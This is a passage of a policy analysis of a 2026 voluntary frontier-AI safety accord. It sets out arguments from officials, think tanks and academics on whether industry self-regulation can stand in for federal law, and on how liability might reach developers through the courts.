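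According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has publicly described the companies' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out. He is now a vice chair of the task force that set their deadlines, while his agency investigates two of the signatories. That could help enforcement, since he knows exactly what the companies promised and also runs the agency that can punish false claims. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the technology, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

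### The case for the accord and the case for a law

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, praised the companies for accepting responsibility and imposing new controls and audits on themselves. He called this "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". Sanger thinks Sacks is right about international agreements. When Xi Jinping visited Washington the week before, the only concrete result on AI was a plan for experts from the two countries to start talking about safety. The Biden administration took about 18 months to get China to agree to a single sentence about keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

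But a treaty is not the only alternative. The United States could pass a law of its own, and Sacks's comparison leaves that out.

The libertarian Cato Institute was also favourable, with more reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There is a good argument for leaving some things open, because nobody has much experience of auditing these systems and a method written into law in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. Six companies that try different auditors might discover what works, but they would have to publish the results for others to learn from them, and they have not promised to.

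Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, drew the opposite lesson from that work. He told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised that pledges "alone would not be enough", which is why it followed them with an executive order. He thinks the rapid advance of AI has made it even clearer that the federal government will have to act. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other AI firms, so his view is unlikely to come from hostility to the industry. But Trump cancelled the order, which shows that a later president can undo this kind of federal action.

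Senator Elizabeth Warren was blunter, calling self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, worried about relying so heavily on self-policing as models improve and their mistakes become more serious. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more sympathetic and saw an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

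Much of this disagreement is about what would happen without the accord. A vague pledge would do harm if it took the pressure off a Congress that was about to pass a law. Duball describes a Congress at an impasse and a president who opposes federal legislation. Johnson, whose chamber would have to pass a bill, said that the House's earlier AI proposals had been "rendered obsolete" by the speed of the technology. This suggests that the accord is more likely to fill a gap than to displace a federal law. The liability that Pascal wants may come through the courts first. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".
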